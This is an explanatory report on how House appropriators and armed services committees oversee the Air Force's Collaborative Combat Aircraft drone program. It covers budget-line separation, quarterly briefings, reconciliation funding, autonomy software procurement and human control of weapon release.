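Winning Increment 1 does not guarantee either company a place in the next batch. The Air Force opened Increment 2 to its whole pool of vendors, and nine unnamed companies had contracts for early prototypes by April 2026, DefenseScoop reported. Officials once expected later drones to be more sophisticated and expensive, but they have since leaned toward cheaper ones that the Air Force could more easily accept losing. General Dale White, who directs the service's most critical weapons programs, said in March that the Air Force was weighing whether to build more of Increment 1 or look more closely at Increment 2. Anduril and General Atomics may therefore have to compete for money with the next batch as well as with each other.

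## What House appropriators have asked about cost and autonomy software

House appropriators have pressed the Air Force mainly on where CCA money goes and whether the program is on schedule. They have said little publicly about the drones' software. The most specific questions about how pilots will control the drones have come from the House Armed Services Committee, which doesn't write the spending bill.

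### Why CCA has its own budget line

The Air Force used to request most CCA money in the same NGAD budget line as money for the crewed fighter. The House Appropriations Committee objected in the report on its FY2026 bill that this "comingling" had "limited Congress' ability to track how funding was allocated" between the two programs during the year.

The department needs approval to move large sums into or out of a budget line, but ordinarily not to move money between two projects within one line. The FY2025 request combined research funding for CCA and the fighter, with CCA making up about 17 percent of the $3.31 billion total. The Air Force could therefore have used drone money to cover an overrun on the fighter, or the reverse, and Congress might have found out only afterward.

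In June 2024, the Air Force sought another $150 million for CCA, reportedly because of "higher than planned costs" (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

The Senate Appropriations Committee also wanted to separate the money, but for a different reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, it proposed the move for FY2025 because the Air Force had paused a planned contract award for the fighter. CCA then received its own line in the tables accompanying that year's full-year continuing resolution. Air & Space Forces Magazine presented the split as a House recommendation for FY2026, but the House committee's text describes it as already made.

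A separate budget line makes a funding change easier to see but doesn't always prevent one. Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, had its own line, with $3.2 billion for FY2025. The Air Force still cut about $1.2 billion of that in its spending plan under the full-year resolution, and the House committee complained that many details were still outstanding.

### The quarterly briefings

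The FY2026 House report also directs the Secretary of the Air Force to brief the congressional defense committees (the appropriations and armed services committees of both chambers) on CCA every quarter. The briefings must give "programmatic updates on schedule and funding", and the report doesn't specify anything further.

That is a light requirement by the committee's own standards. The committee used identical wording for the F-47, but it asked for more on Sentinel, including spending data, interim schedules, milestones and industrial base needs. It also wanted a written report on new B-52 flight simulators, with costs broken down by year and budget line. Sentinel had breached a legal limit on cost growth, which probably explains much of the difference.

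The committee also lacked information because it wrote the bill without a full budget request. McCollum called that "a huge problem" on the House floor in July 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025).

The House's dollar figure for CCA changed in negotiations with the Senate. The briefing order was more likely to remain in effect, because the joint explanatory statement for the FY2026 act gives language in the House report the same weight as its own, except where the statement contradicts it. Committee reports are not law, but agencies generally follow such instructions because the same committees write the next year's bill.

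The order takes effect in the quarter after enactment. The President signed the act on 3 February 2026, so the first briefing was due between April and June, and the third is due by the end of December. Such briefings rarely produce a public document, so outsiders can't learn from them whether the Air Force has kept to its cost goal.

### Calvert's objection to mandatory funding

Mandatory funding weakens the control that a separate budget line was supposed to provide. Most of CCA's FY2026 money came from the 2025 reconciliation act, which Congress passed without the usual funding tables.

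At the subcommittee's 30 April 2026 hearing on the Air Force's FY2027 budget, Calvert told officials that he would put "your priority needs either in the base budget or in the supplemental", according to the Congressional Research Service. The base budget is the regular annual request, and the supplemental is an extra appropriation, in this case for operations against Iran. Both go through his subcommittee, but a reconciliation bill does not.

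Nine days before Calvert's comments, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters why the administration had requested mandatory money. He said it was for "kind of a one-time plus up" in areas where the department wanted to spend more, and that it gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the funds.

Hurst was explaining the FY2027 request, which contains no mandatory money for CCA. His reasoning only partly fits the program's FY2026 money. That money is flexible, since the Air Force has until September 2029 to commit the $678 million. But it was hardly a one-time increase, because it paid for most of a year's work on a continuing program, and the Air Force then requested much more for the next year, all of it discretionary.

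The committee makes a similar but stronger complaint in its FY2027 report, calling the use of two separate bills for munitions contracts "risky and uncoordinated", according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt ‘War Department’ renaming* (2026). The report also shows how a split request can mislead on price. The department said its discretionary request would buy 32 F-35s, but the committee calculated that the money would buy only six under current financial assumptions. Nobody outside the government can run the same check on CCA, because the request leaves the number of aircraft blank.

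Democrats on the committee share the objection. In *Ranking Member Betty McCollum Statement at the Full Committee Markup* (2026), McCollum said she agreed "totally" with Calvert that reconciliation was the wrong way to fund the department. She noted that the department took ten months to tell Congress how it would spend the roughly $150 billion it received in 2025.

Members agreed on the principle but not on a remedy. Rosa DeLauro, the full committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to put the 2025 reconciliation money, including the $678 million for CCA, under the same oversight and conditions as ordinary appropriations. Breaking Defense reported that the committee defeated it, 27 to 32. Republicans said in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) that the amendment "inappropriately merged separate legislative processes".

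Calvert's bill would tighten control by halving the department's general authority to transfer money, from $6 billion to $3 billion. McCollum applauded the cut, arguing that officials with less room to move money would be more willing to give Congress the information it needs for oversight.

### How the Air Force buys the software

Software spending is harder to identify in the budget than in the contracts. The Air Force buys mission autonomy software from different suppliers than the aircraft, but it develops the software within the CCA program. HigherGov, a company that compiles federal contracting data, lists "mission-integrated autonomy" among the goals of the program's research funding. The CCA line therefore shows how much the Air Force spends on the program's research, but not how much of that goes to software. Appropriators had a larger version of this problem with the NGAD line.

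The software handles tasks such as navigation and maneuvering, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). Buying it separately lets the Air Force drop a weak supplier and keep the aircraft. The Air Force could also put one company's software on both the FQ-42A and the FQ-44A, so pilots wouldn't have to learn two sets of behavior.

For this to work, the software has to connect to any aircraft in the same way. The Air Force has written a standard for the connection, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). According to Defense Daily's *Air Force CCA Mission Autonomy Phase Begins*, the standard is meant to let the service add new software from any vendor to major weapon systems without much difficulty.

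Government ownership matters because an aircraft manufacturer that controlled the connection could charge for every change or favor its own product. Anduril has such a product in Lattice, its software for teaming humans with machines, which the Congressional Research Service says the company is integrating with its aircraft.

When different companies supply the aircraft and the mission software, the Air Force has to work out which one must fix a malfunction. The fault could lie with the aircraft, the software or the way the two exchange data. Responsibility was easier to assign after the April crash because General Atomics was responsible for both the aircraft and the faulty autopilot.

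Accounts differ on how many companies received the June 2026 software awards. The Air Force's announcement, as listed by Edwards Air Force Base, refers to a "competitive marketplace for mission-autonomy software from six vendors". *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) also gives six. Some other accounts say the competition has narrowed to three. Six is the better figure for the contracts because it comes from the buyer. The smaller number may include only the companies furthest along.

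The Air Force has chosen its aircraft manufacturers for Increment 1, while its software suppliers are still competing. Because software improves faster than airframes, the service can benefit from waiting for the best version. But the first production aircraft could be ready before the software meant to make them useful.

### Test results and human control of weapons

The Air Force announced on 12 February 2026 that it had validated the open architecture. By then, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI were integrating their software through it and had started semi-autonomous flight tests, Defense Daily reported. Their use of the same standard is decent evidence that it works, but doesn't establish that either company's software performs well in combat.

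The public record of these tests is mostly milestones, such as a first flight or a first missile shot. Judging reliability would require other information, such as how often a human had to intervene, how the software behaved when it lost its data link, and how it performed against an opponent trying to confuse it. The Air Force has good reason to keep some of that secret, but the appropriations committees routinely handle classified material and could ask for it.

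The Air Force's stated rule is that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. The rule does not specify how much of the work before that decision the software may do, such as finding a target, moving the drone into position or recommending a shot. An operator directing several drones with a few seconds to decide may have little choice but to trust the display, so its design affects how much control the human really has.

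A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic brought the wider debate over autonomous weapons to Congress in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for that purpose. The dispute was about Anthropic's general-purpose models, so it isn't evidence about the software on CCA.

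### What appropriators have said about autonomy

The CCA passage in the FY2026 House report is two paragraphs long and covers the budget line, the recommended amount and the briefings. It does not mention autonomy, software or human control of weapons.

A year earlier, the committee had praised the program in its report on the FY2025 bill but trimmed its funding, according to *House appropriators want to slightly trim CCA dollars while touting program's success* (Montalbano, 2024).

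The FY2027 bill would require a "Modular Open Systems Approach", meaning that the department must design systems with standard connections so that it can replace one supplier's parts with another's. A-GRA applies the same idea to drone software. The House Appropriations Committee says the requirement protects competition and readiness, so it bears on who may supply the software and how easily the Air Force can replace it, but it doesn't set a standard for how the software must behave.

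The same bill would provide $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organization separate from the CCA program. The funding is a sign of support for autonomous systems in general, but it is little evidence of what members think about letting software do more of a fighter's work.

Committee Republicans also said they had rejected a Democratic amendment that would have "stifled AI innovation", but their announcement doesn't describe what the amendment would have done. *Republicans Advance Largest Pentagon Budget in History while Cutting Billions* (2026), from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, lists nine amendments, none on AI or autonomous weapons, so it would be a mistake to treat the rejected amendment as a vote on CCA.

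Democrats objected to a provision that lets the Defense Secretary cut $1 billion across the department based on what they called "the false assumption of savings" from AI tools. Their objection was about office efficiency and congressional control of spending. McCollum's markup statement criticized the same cut and did not mention CCA or autonomous weapons.

In the FY2026 report and in the leaders' public statements on the FY2027 bill, House appropriators set no conditions on how CCA software should perform or how humans should supervise it. The published material doesn't show what individual members think about the software, and some may have raised it with officials in private or in the subcommittee's classified sessions.

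### What the armed services committees asked

The House Armed Services Committee went further in the report on its FY2026 authorization bill, directing a briefing on the missions planned for CCA and how they would affect cost, schedule and operations. The Congressional Research Service says the briefing was also to cover the interfaces pilots and other operators would use to control the drones, and whether the Air Force could move from prototypes to full-scale production.

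The questions about missions and interfaces are linked, because once the Air Force settles on the missions, it can say how much the software has to do and what the pilot has to see. For example, a drone that carries a missile for a nearby fighter needs less independence, and less from its operator, than one that searches for targets on its own.

The Senate Armed Services Committee instead asked how the Air Force would fit the F-35, the National Guard and the Reserve into CCA operations, and whether the Experimental Operations Unit duplicated other testing.

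An amendment by Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican, stated that the House Armed Services Committee expected full-scale production of Increment 1 "as soon as possible" after successful flight demonstrations, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants USAF to Lay Out Plan for Full-Scale Production*.

Broader proposals on autonomous weapons have also come from outside the appropriations process. An amendment dated 23 June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), covers weapons and AI systems that humans could not reliably shut down. Its general language would apply to far more than one aircraft program.

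### Should appropriators set conditions on the software?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the software to the armed services committees. They write the law that sets policy for new programs, and they have already asked about operator interfaces. Rules on human control of weapons ought to apply to every service, so a single Air Force budget line would be an odd place for them. Instructions from appropriators could also duplicate or conflict with those from the armed services committees.

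But on other programs, House appropriators commonly look beyond bookkeeping to technical readiness. For FY2027 they cut funding for the Army's XM30 infantry vehicle from about $547 million to $33 million, judging the money "early to need", Breaking Defense reported. They also required the Navy to report on the design of its planned battleship. In its FY2026 report, the House Appropriations Committee ordered a review of how the Space Force planned to buy a satellite system for nuclear command, because it considered the method unsuitable for such a complex program.

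Appropriators can also withhold money until an agency does something, which is a stronger tool than a briefing. At the June markup, Democrats proposed limiting Pete Hegseth's travel budget by 25 percent until he justified removing certain officers from consideration for promotion. The committee could likewise withhold part of the CCA procurement money until the Air Force reported on its software tests.

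Holding back production money could leave factories idle and raise the price of each aircraft, even if the software turned out to be fine. Requiring written test results and a separate figure for software spending would cost much less and still let members see whether the aircraft and software were advancing together.

On balance, the case for some appropriations oversight of the software is stronger for FY2027 than before. When the program was paying for prototypes, a software problem would mostly have caused delays. The House bill would now pay for production aircraft whose usefulness depends on software that several companies are still competing to supply. Members could start asking about the software without a new law, because the Air Force must already brief them every quarter.
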